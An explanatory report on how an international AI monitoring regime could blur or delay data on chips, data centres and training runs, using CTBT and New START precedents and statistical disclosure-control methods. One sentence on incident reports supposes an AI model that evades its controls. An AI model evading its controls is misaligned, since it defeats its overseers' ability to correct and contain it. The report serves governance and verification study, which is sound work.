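# Coarsened and delayed release of international AI monitoring data

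## What would an international AI monitoring system record, and why blur or delay it?

Under international AI monitoring, states would collect and share figures on the specialised chips, data centres and large computing jobs behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed it to check whether countries keep an agreement that limits dangerous AI development. Many of the figures are commercial or military secrets, and governments and companies may refuse to hand them over if rivals could read them. To address this, the data could be coarsened, which means releasing less detail than was collected. A release might give a national total instead of a figure for each site, a range such as 2 to 10 megawatts instead of an exact capacity, a rounded number, or a blank. The data could also be placed under an embargo, a fixed wait between the end of a reporting period and the release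 of its data.

Blurred or late figures also make violations harder to detect. How coarse and how late can the data be while still revealing a broken agreement, or a dangerous computing job in time to stop it? How much secrecy do states and companies get in exchange?

### The proposals

No international AI monitoring system exists, and high-level political demand for one is recent. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He urged member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In the UN's own news text, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global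 Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asks states only to "begin discussions", with "basic transparency requirements" among the topics. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to carry the idea forward. The call does not specify which data states would share or who would see them, so those details have to come from researchers' designs.

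*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a simple system called the Global AI Monitoring Network. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026 for about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students. The network would gather power-grid data, chip export figures, patterns in cloud computing use, and telemetry (readings that operators would volunteer from their own machines). Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd or a state asked, and would visit the largest facilities routinely.

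Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their design on a comparison of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Inspectors who worked for an international organisation relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. The design therefore puts continuous monitoring first and visits second, and includes automatic triggers for inspections. One model for it is the network that detects nuclear tests. The design is a sketch, and they give no figure for how finely or how often the network would measure and say little about who would see the results.

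Other designs would collect much the same data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, five include reports on how owners use their computing power, and five include monitoring of electricity consumption. The most detailed of the eight is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that argues for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. The draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), specifies what each state would declare, to whom and how often, so it is a useful test case even for readers who think its limits are far too strict.

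### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A training run is the computing job that creates or alters an AI model by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers carry out. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Analysts compare different kinds of AI chip using a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put that capacity at 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP.

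A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody knows how large a run must be to be dangerous, so proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that give a figure for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less computing, so any threshold would probably have to fall over time. This matters for coarsening because a lower threshold would cover smaller facilities, which are the easiest to miss in a total.

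### What a rival could learn from the exact figures

Advocates of monitoring acknowledge that it could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" and finds it most acute where facts as basic as location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. Some kinds of data reveal more than others.

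Under the MIRI draft, each state would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A competing company could work out from the register how large a model its rival can train and how fast, and the transfer notices would show where the rival is about to expand. A hostile state could use the register as a list of targets for sabotage or attack. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in a few declared places partly because that makes them easier to disable, but this would also help an attacker who obtained the list.

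Some of this is public already. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined intelligence agency would find more. Even so, the gap suggests that how many chips a big company owns is much less secret than which buildings they are in, and that releasing only national or company totals would protect information that isn't already public.

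Data centre capacity, which operators usually state in megawatts of electric power, is nearly the same information as a chip count. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, so anyone who knows the power supply and the type of chip can estimate the number of chips. Keeping chip counts secret while publishing exact megawatts would therefore hide very little. Planned capacity would also show competitors how much a company intends to invest, and foreign governments how fast a country's AI industry can grow. The existence of a large site is hard to keep secret whatever the treaty allows. In the one open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, satellite images were enough to recognise data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but not smaller ones.

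Declared training runs are more sensitive. The MIRI draft would require a state to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The code and data would reveal the developer's methods to a competitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protecting models, data and code from theft as the core of confidentiality. The FLOP figure alone reveals less, but combined with a start date and a chip count, it would let a competitor estimate when the next model will be ready and roughly what it cost. A rival government could also see how close the other side is working to the limit, and might decide to do the same.

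Power readings can reveal the same facts indirectly. Large training runs use a lot of power for a long time, and monitors can estimate the number of FLOP from that consumption, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Frequent readings could also show when a run started, paused or stopped. Power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, which hampers spies as much as inspectors. But MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research notes that verifiers with temporary access to sample jobs could learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic come from harmless work. A competitor with the same chips could presumably learn these patterns by running its own sample jobs.

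Incident reports differ from other monitoring records because their value to others lies in the detail. Guterres asked in Barbados for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. An exact account of how a model evaded its controls, or how thieves reached its parameters, would help other developers fix the same flaw. It would also help attackers exploit the flaw before it is fixed, and give competitors material to use with customers and regulators. A quarterly count of incidents would avoid both dangers but teach other developers almost nothing. Delaying these reports until the developer has fixed the flaw therefore makes more sense than coarsening them, although every other developer with the same flaw stays exposed in the meantime.

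### Where in the chain the blurring happens

A treaty can blur or hold back data at the point where instruments and declarations record it, where the secretariat sees it, or where the secretariat releases it. The secretariat is the international staff who would collect and process the data for the member states. Release means passing data on to those states or to the public. Discussions of secrecy often do not distinguish these three points, though the results of blurring or holding back data are quite different at each.

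Blurring data at the point of measurement protects secrecy best, because nobody can leak or steal a detail that was never recorded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that would prove where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. The response time limits how far away a chip can be, and the check may reveal only its general location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme by the researchers Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The drawback is that the missing detail can't be recovered, so if suspicion arises a year later, the secretariat must start a new investigation.

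A data centre can instead keep full records and let the secretariat see only part of them. In the MIRI draft, staff of the treaty's technical body could read training code and data under supervision at the facility, but inspectors could not take any data away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a more technical version called confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and learn only the result. A secretariat might use it to confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold without learning the total. The board doubts that the feature would withstand every state's capabilities. An older worry is that the full record, though it survives for a later audit, stays with the party under suspicion.

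If the data are blurred only at release, the secretariat keeps the exact figures and its full ability to detect violations. But a state that receives only national totals has to trust the secretariat's conclusions because it cannot check them, and the secretariat's files become a valuable target for intelligence services. Different states can also receive different releases. The MIRI draft would have the technical body share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, to support their own checks, and would let those two countries grant selected other states access to sensitive information.

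Delay can likewise affect the secretariat or only outsiders. If operators store their power readings and hand them over once a quarter, the secretariat can't see any of that quarter's readings until the quarter ends. If it receives the readings immediately and publishes them a year later, the delay affects only outsiders.

### Early warning and verification

Whether a delay does harm depends on what the data are for. Early warning must come soon enough to stop or limit a dangerous activity. Verification, which establishes whether a state is keeping an agreement, can happen afterwards. The MIRI draft provides for both. The report before a training run, the written approval by inspectors and the power to order a pause serve early warning, while the 90-day chip register mainly serves verification.

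Verification can work well with old data. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre logs what its chips do. Verifiers check the log, partly by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Verifiers can count March's chip-hours as accurately in June as in March, provided nobody has tampered with the log, so a three-month embargo would do little to weaken this method. The same embargo would make early warning almost useless against a forbidden run that took three weeks, because the run would end before the data was released.

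People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about acceptable delay. Late discovery can still deter cheating, because a government that expects to be exposed and heavily penalized months later may decide not to cheat. That may be enough for limits whose breach does gradual damage. Scher and colleagues think relying on late discovery is hopeless for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because they believe its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". On that premise, even a perfect record of the violation would be useless if it arrived afterwards.

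A warning also does not stop a run by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open the response, which takes time too. States have to confer, and inspectors have to travel. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for all of this before the run finishes.

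## How do nuclear treaties share data with states and with the public?

Two nuclear arms control treaties have balanced openness and secrecy very differently. Every government that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, can get monitoring data within minutes. Under New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, the two governments exchanged detailed files twice a year, but the public saw only a few totals.

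### From tremor to bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, which is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories (CTBTO, *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, 2025). In February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026). As of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, but the network operates provisionally.

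Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, and only they can prove that an explosion detected by the other stations was nuclear.

Each station digitally signs its data so that recipients can check that nobody has altered them. Most of the stations that record waves transmit continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, while auxiliary seismic stations send segments of their recordings on request. Continuous stations must deliver at least 98 per cent of the expected data, and 97 per cent within five minutes of recording (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, *CTBTO*). In 2024 the main seismic stations fell short of this, with an average data availability of about 88 per cent,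 by the CTBTO's own figures.

The centre's computers search each station's record for signals and then work out which signals from the various stations belong to the same event. The results go to signatories in stages. The schedule below comes from the CTBTO's web page *International Data Centre*, except for the five-minute figure, which is the specification given by Coyne and colleagues.

| What signatories receive | When | What goes into it |
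|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Mostly within 5 minutes | Signals from the stations that transmit continuously |
| First automatic list of events | 1 hour | Main seismic stations and hydroacoustic stations |
| Second automatic list | 4 hours | Adds auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound |
| Third automatic list | 6 hours | Adds data that arrived late |
| Reviewed bulletin | 2 days | Events that analysts have checked and corrected |
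| Reviewed radionuclide report | About 3 days after a station collects the air sample | Radioactive particles and gases in the sample |

The radionuclide report can come much later than the table suggests, since the wind may take days or weeks to carry radionuclides to a station. The reviewed bulletin may also take longer than two days in practice. Coyne and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the centre was aiming for ten days during provisional operation, and for 48 hours only once the treaty was in force, which it still isn't.

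Analysts first check the events when they prepare the reviewed bulletin. They go through every event on the third list, remove false ones, correct the locations and look for events that the computers missed. They remove about half the events, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. A program then removes events that look natural and lists the rest as potentially suspicious, but it does not classify the weakest ones. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the data centre, put about 35 per cent of reviewed events in a "not considered" category because their magnitude is below 3.5.

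The network reports quickly mainly to support verification. Early warning matters little because a nuclear test is over in a fraction of a second, before any data could help stop it. Coyne and colleagues trace the deadlines partly to the treaty's provision for on-site inspections, which have their own timetables. Inspectors must arrive quickly because the aftershocks and radioactive gas they look for fade.

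Signatories receive the raw recordings as well as the lists. The CTBTO stresses that the data belong to the member states and that each state makes the final judgement on a suspicious event. A government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can redo the analysis. A country without seismologists can make little use of the data, so the organisation also supplies software and training. In a notice from about 2013, the CTBTO set a limit of 6 institutions and 28 users for each state, and counted more than 1,500 users in around 130 countries.

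### What outsiders get

Scientists outside this circle can apply for free access to data, on terms listed in the CTBTO's *vDec*. Their organisation must describe a project and sign a confidentiality contract. It receives only the recordings that the study needs, within limits of time and area. Up to three people may request data under a contract, and they must state their nationality. They may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass it on.

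National tsunami warning centres are connected to the monitoring network and receive its data in real time. The instruments that detect nuclear explosions also detect large undersea earthquakes, and a coastal warning is worthless if it arrives late. Governments made this exception for a specific use, letting the centres have undelayed, full-detail data for tsunami warnings.

The public can look up where and when the analysts placed an event, but the CTBTO will not give out the recordings they relied on. The data centre passes its reviewed bulletin to the International Seismological Centre, which includes it in a free catalogue of earthquakes and explosions, as Coyne and colleagues explain.

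Restricting access also gives governments a reason to join. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015) reported that thirteen countries, including India and Pakistan, had not signed the treaty, so their researchers could get data only through partners in other countries. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, was urging Indian institutions to begin scientific cooperation in the hope that India would eventually take part in the data exchange. An AI monitoring body could also encourage governments to join by restricting access to its data, if the data were good enough for them to want.

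### Fukushima and Nyonoksa

These rules drew criticism in March 2011, when reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. The network's radionuclide stations, including one at Takasaki in Japan, tracked the radioactive material as it spread around the northern hemisphere. Governments received the readings, but the public did not, because the CTBTO could give data only to its member states. Scientists and journalists complained that they could not get one of the world's best sets of measurements during an emergency.

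The accident was already public, and confidentiality protected neither a weapon nor a company. There was still some reason for caution, because raw readings without an explanation might have frightened people thousands of kilometres away, where the doses were tiny. Some national institutes worked around the confidentiality rules by publishing their own analyses. Austria's weather service, for example, used the network's readings to estimate how much iodine and caesium had escaped. The CTBTO also began sharing data with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. The CTBTO's members had written the access rules with bomb tests in mind, and had not settled in advance who could release the readings if they mattered for something else. A treaty on AI could have the same problem if its monitors detected a dangerous incident that broke no rule.

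On 8 August 2019, an explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. Within days, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting data, first Dubna and Kirov, then Bilibino and Zalesovo. The operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that supplying the data was voluntary. Many Western experts suspected that Russia wanted to hide what radioactive particles would reveal about the device. Bilibino and Zalesovo came back online later that month and began sending the missing data.

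Russia is not the only host to face such suspicions. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, the US State Department's 2020 report noted that China had a practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on its territory. A host can always cut off a station's data, but fast transmission makes the gap obvious because the centre expects data every few minutes. If stations reported once a quarter, a host could switch one off for two months and nobody outside would know until the report came due.

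### An accusation more than five years late

The network's archive became relevant to a dispute on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. China denied the accusation.

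The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. It added that the network can detect explosions of at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Five days later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a Chinese ambassador quoted the statement as proof that the accusation was groundless.

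On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time, 09:18 UTC, and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. This does not contradict the CTBTO's earlier statement, but that statement was a summary, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the instruments had recorded nothing.

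Independent seismologists could examine the signal too. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, said the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). But he said the signal was weak and came from a single station, so an earthquake was still possible. He estimated that if it was a nuclear test, its apparent yield was perhaps tens of tonnes. A device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, could have yielded hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne. The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Japan Institute of International Affairs, 2026) places them more than a hundred kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur.

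How much a person could find out about China's alleged 2020 nuclear test depended on the kind of data they consulted. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site that day. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found that the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one event in the surrounding region over three days. That event came more than an hour after the alleged test and was too strong to be mistaken for it. The 09:18 signals were therefore missing from the bulletin, though they remained in the raw recordings.

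Kitov reanalysed those recordings with a newer method, which compares each stretch of data with the waveforms of past events from the same area. It produced 30 possible events where the bulletin had one. Analysts have not checked these events. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry, and Kitov does not identify any as the alleged test. A full archive lets investigators apply newer methods to old data, as Kitov did. Old recordings also help analysts interpret new ones. Liang cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at a known test site if it had records of past tests there for comparison.

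The archive did not settle the dispute, though. PISM (2026) considers it hard to resolve objectively, given the time that has passed and the lack of on-site inspections. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that the designers never meant the network to work alone. The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, but formally these can't be used until it enters into force. In the meantime, the Arms Control Association favours voluntary steps. It points to a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then a senior US nuclear official, that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's small permitted experiments.

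For AI monitoring, the case supports keeping exact records for years, even if the secretariat releases only summaries. If the CTBTO had kept only its reviewed bulletin, there would have been no signal to argue about in 2026. The case also shows why detection thresholds matter. An archive preserves only what the instruments picked up, so six years of storage did not make a violation that was barely measurable in 2020 any easier to measure.

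### New START: details for the parties, totals for the public

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The sensitive facts were the numbers of weapons. Twice a year, each side sent the other a file on its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, broken down by type and base, with data as of 1 March and 1 September. Between exchanges, they notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, usually within days. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year to check the file against what was at the base.

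Under New START, the public saw three totals for each country: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. In the last set to cover both countries, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420, so the public could check that both figures were below the limit of 1,550. Russia was only one warhead under the limit, so its compliance depended on the count being right. Only the other government had the base-by-base figures and the inspectors to judge that, so the totals informed the public about the treaty but were of little use for detecting cheating.

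The arrangement ended in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and it did not send the data due that March. The United States withheld its own detailed file in response. It still published its totals that May, hoping Russia would do the same, but Russia did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as StratNews Global reports, the day before DiNanno's accusation in Geneva.

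The detailed exchange and the public totals broke down together because both depended on what each government chose to declare. The United States and Russia still had their satellites and other intelligence, but the public had no comparable fallback. A national total of AI chips would be just as fragile if it came only from a state's own declaration.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The test-ban network is an attractive model for AI because it is international, fast and open to every signatory. But its openness was unusually easy to agree on because seismic signals have little commercial value. A register of AI chips would reveal a good deal about a company's plans to its rivals.

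An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the government responsible wants it to. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the station that recorded the 2020 events, PS23, is in Kazakhstan. A government gives up less by agreeing to share a signal that its neighbours can measure anyway. Most chip counts and power readings would have to come from inside the data centre or from a utility in the same country. That makes them more valuable to a spy and much easier for the host to cut off, and no station across the border could replace them.

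Even with these advantages, governments kept the raw test-ban recordings among themselves, put scientists under contract, and in some cases apparently interfered with stations on their own soil. AI companies and their governments seem unlikely to accept more openness for monitoring data that reveal more than those recordings do.

Some AI data, such as satellite images of large data centres, resemble seismic signals because they are collected from outside the site. States could share them in full and immediately without revealing much. New START is the closer precedent for the chip register, since both concern the number and location of strategically important machines. It shows that hostile governments will sometimes share detailed figures with each other but withhold them from everyone else.

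New START is an imperfect precedent for an AI treaty. It had two parties with similar arsenals, and each received data comparable to what it gave. An AI treaty might have dozens of members, most with few chips to declare and some with close ties to a competitor of the companies whose data is shared. Each additional recipient is also another place from which the data could leak. Under New START, a full count every six months, with notices in between, was frequent enough because missiles and submarines take years to build. A training run can be over in weeks, and a register of chips would not reveal it because the chips would be in the same building before and after.

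## What are the ways to blur or delay figures, and how much secrecy does each buy?

National statistics offices have long dealt with this problem. They publish totals for whole industries, which a firm's competitors can read, but must by law keep each firm's figures secret. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that European offices use. Some methods remove detail by merging categories or leaving figures out. Others change the figures slightly, so that a reader can't be sure of any single one.

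The table shows how these methods would change AI monitoring data for an invented country. Its four AI companies own chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and company A has 80 per cent of that total. The last three columns show the same holdings after blurring.

| Company | True holdings | Size band | Ordinary rounding to 10,000 | Controlled rounding to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 50,000 or more | 80,000 | 80,000 |
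| B | 14,000 | 10,000 to 49,999 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 4,000 | Under 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,000 | Under 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Country | 100,000 | – | 100,000 | 100,000 |

### Country totals

With aggregation, the secretariat would release only the country's total of 100,000. This protects company A poorly. No company can own more than the total, so a reader who knows that A dominates the industry can take 100,000 as a ceiling for A's holdings, which is only 25 per cent too high. An error of that size would hardly matter to a rival government, because the two thresholds for training runs in the MIRI draft are a factor of 100 apart.

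Company B can estimate A's holdings more closely by subtracting its own 14,000 from the total. It concludes that A has at most 86,000, which is 7.5 per cent too high. The error is the combined holdings of C and D. If B and C pooled their figures, or if one financial adviser worked for both, the ceiling would drop to 82,000. Had the four companies owned 25,000 each, the same total would have hidden their holdings well, since each could have concluded only that a rival had at most 75,000.

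An average is no safer than a total if readers know how many companies or sites it covers, because they can multiply to recover the total. Hundepool and colleagues make a similar point about average wages when outsiders can estimate the number of employees. Adding figures over time hides short-term peaks, so an annual total of chip-hours would conceal the three months in which a company ran all its chips at full power.

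### Rules for leaving a total out

Statistics offices use three rules to decide which totals to suppress. Hundepool and colleagues give them as formulas, and *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office. In the table, X is the total, N is the number of contributors, and x₁, x₂ and so on are their contributions, largest first.

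| Rule | Suppress the total if | Result for the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | N < m, usually with m = 3 | Release, since N = 4 |
| Dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X | With n = 1 and k = 75, suppress, since 80,000 > 75,000 |
| p-percent | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ | With p = 10, suppress, since 6,000 < 8,000 |

A published total usually needs at least three contributors, because with only two, either could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. The EU publishes a figure only if it covers at least three data centres. But a minimum count doesn't account for the contributors' sizes, so it would allow the invented country's total to be published.

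A dominance rule takes account of size, but it can fail to account for what the second-largest company knows. If k were 90 instead of 75, the rule would release the total because A has only 80 per cent, even though B can estimate A's holdings to within 7.5 per cent. Hundepool and colleagues recommend the p-percent rule, which suppresses the total if the error in B's estimate would be less than p per cent of A's true holdings.

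Even this rule is too lenient if companies know something about their smaller rivals. With p at 5, the rule would allow the total to be released, because C and D's combined 6,000 is more than 5 per cent of A's 80,000. But if B can guess that 6,000 to within 50 per cent, it can estimate A's holdings to within 3,000, or less than 4 per cent. An extended version of the rule corrects for this by dividing p by the guess's margin of error, here one half, which raises p from 5 to 10 and keeps the total secret.

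A guess of that quality about a large AI company is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in December 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 842,000 to 1.717 million. Anthropic's competitors may well know more than Epoch does.

Statisticians keep the values of k and p confidential. If B knew that p was 10, it could infer from any published total that the companies outside the top two together owned at least a tenth as much as the largest company, and could lower its upper estimate of the largest company's holdings by about 9 per cent. Keeping the values secret would be hard under an AI treaty, since dozens of governments would want to negotiate them. The governments might instead agree on a range and let the secretariat choose within it in private.

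The treaty would also have to define a contributor. Three data centres might all belong to one company, so Hundepool and colleagues add up a company's branches before they apply the rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A total could pass the rules for owners even if a single tenant used nearly all the chips counted in it, so the secretariat would have to apply the rules to both owners and users.

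A total for American companies would probably pass the test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 25 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the five largest American owners together more than 70 per cent. Even if the second-largest owned as much as Google, the other three would hold at least 20 per cent, far more than a tenth of Google's share. The total for a country with one dominant company and a few small ones would fail, and the secretariat would have to leave it blank.

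Companies can prevent some of these blanks by consenting to publication. If A waived its protection, the rule would protect B, the largest company that had not. The companies other than A and B together have 6,000, far more than 10 per cent of B's 14,000, so the secretariat could release the total. Some AI companies might agree readily, because they already advertise their size. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The rules for European foreign trade statistics go further and give special protection only to firms that request it, because the standard rules would blank out so much of those very detailed tables.

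### One blank is rarely enough

Leaving out a figure does not keep it secret if readers can calculate it from the others. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of an industry with three branches and a total output of €56,600 million, where the statistical office has suppressed one branch's figure. The other two branches produced €47,600 million and €8,002 million, so the missing branch must have produced €998 million. To prevent this calculation, the office must suppress a second, harmless figure or withhold the industry total.

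The same would happen with countries. Suppose the secretariat publishes a regional total of 160,000 H100-equivalents for the invented country and two neighbours, which have 40,000 and 20,000. If it suppresses only the first country's figure, anyone can subtract the neighbours' figures from the total to get 100,000. If it also suppresses the 40,000, readers learn only that the two missing figures add up to 140,000. But if analysts already know that this neighbour has between 30,000 and 50,000, they can work out that the first country has between 90,000 and 110,000. Suppressing the neighbour's figure therefore protects the first country only to the extent that outsiders don't already know that figure, and the neighbour loses its entry in the table to protect another country.

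### Size bands

A size band gives the lowest and highest possible values, and the ratio between them determines how much secrecy it provides. Someone who knows only that a data centre has between 2 and 10 megawatts can guess 4.5 and be wrong by a factor of 2.2 at most. For a band from 100 to 200 megawatts, the best guess is about 141, which is wrong by a factor of 1.4 at most.

That second band would protect very little. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large sites from their cooling equipment, and the *Methodology* for its data centre database puts these estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. The band would therefore tell outsiders little they couldn't already work out about a large site that satellites can see, and companies would give up little by allowing it. It would reveal more about sites of 2 to 10 megawatts, because satellites often miss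 them altogether.

The largest companies or sites are often alone in their band, so even a wide band would identify them. An open top band, such as "50,000 or more", has no upper limit. It would conceal whether company A had 80,000 H100-equivalents or 800,000, as long as the secretariat did not also release the country total. With the total, anyone could work out that A has at most 90,000, because B's band starts at 10,000. B knows its own holdings and that C and D have fewer than 10,000 each, so it could place A between 66,000 and 86,000.

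Bands also reveal more when a company moves from one to the next. A company that appears under "10,000 to 49,999" in March and "50,000 or more" in June must have reached 50,000 in between. If releases are frequent, a rival would learn nearly the exact figure at the time of the move. Wider bands make these moves rarer, and longer reporting periods make it harder to tell when they happened.

### Rounding

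Ordinary rounding moves every figure to the nearest multiple of a chosen base. With a base of 10,000, company A's figure stays at 80,000, and a reader knows the true figure is between 75,000 and 85,000, an error of about 6 per cent at most. Company D's 2,000 becomes zero. The method thus hides the smallest companies best, although the largest one probably has the most to protect. A base of 20,000 would widen A's range to between 70,000 and 90,000.

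The rounded figures may not add up, and readers can use the mismatch to narrow down the true counts. For example, if the secretariat rounds counts of data centres to the nearest 5, a table could show 0 for each of a country's two regions and 5 for the whole country. Each region then has at most two data centres and the country has at least three, so one region must have exactly two and the other must have one or two. According to sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, the same handbook's online chapter on tables of counts, ordinary rounding is too easy to undo to keep counts confidential.

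Random rounding moves a figure up or down by chance, with better odds for the nearer multiple. B's 14,000 would have a 60 per cent chance of becoming 10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of becoming 20,000. Over many draws the average is correct, which is good for statistics but endangers secrecy if the secretariat makes a new draw for each release. If B's holdings did not change for four years, a rival could average the 16 quarterly figures and would typically come within about 1,200 of the truth.

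The Australian Bureau of Statistics used the cell key method in its 2006 census to stop people from removing random alterations by averaging a figure across tables. Each person or firm gets a permanent random number, and the sum of the contributors' numbers determines how much the bureau alters a figure. The same group of contributors therefore gets the same alteration in every table.

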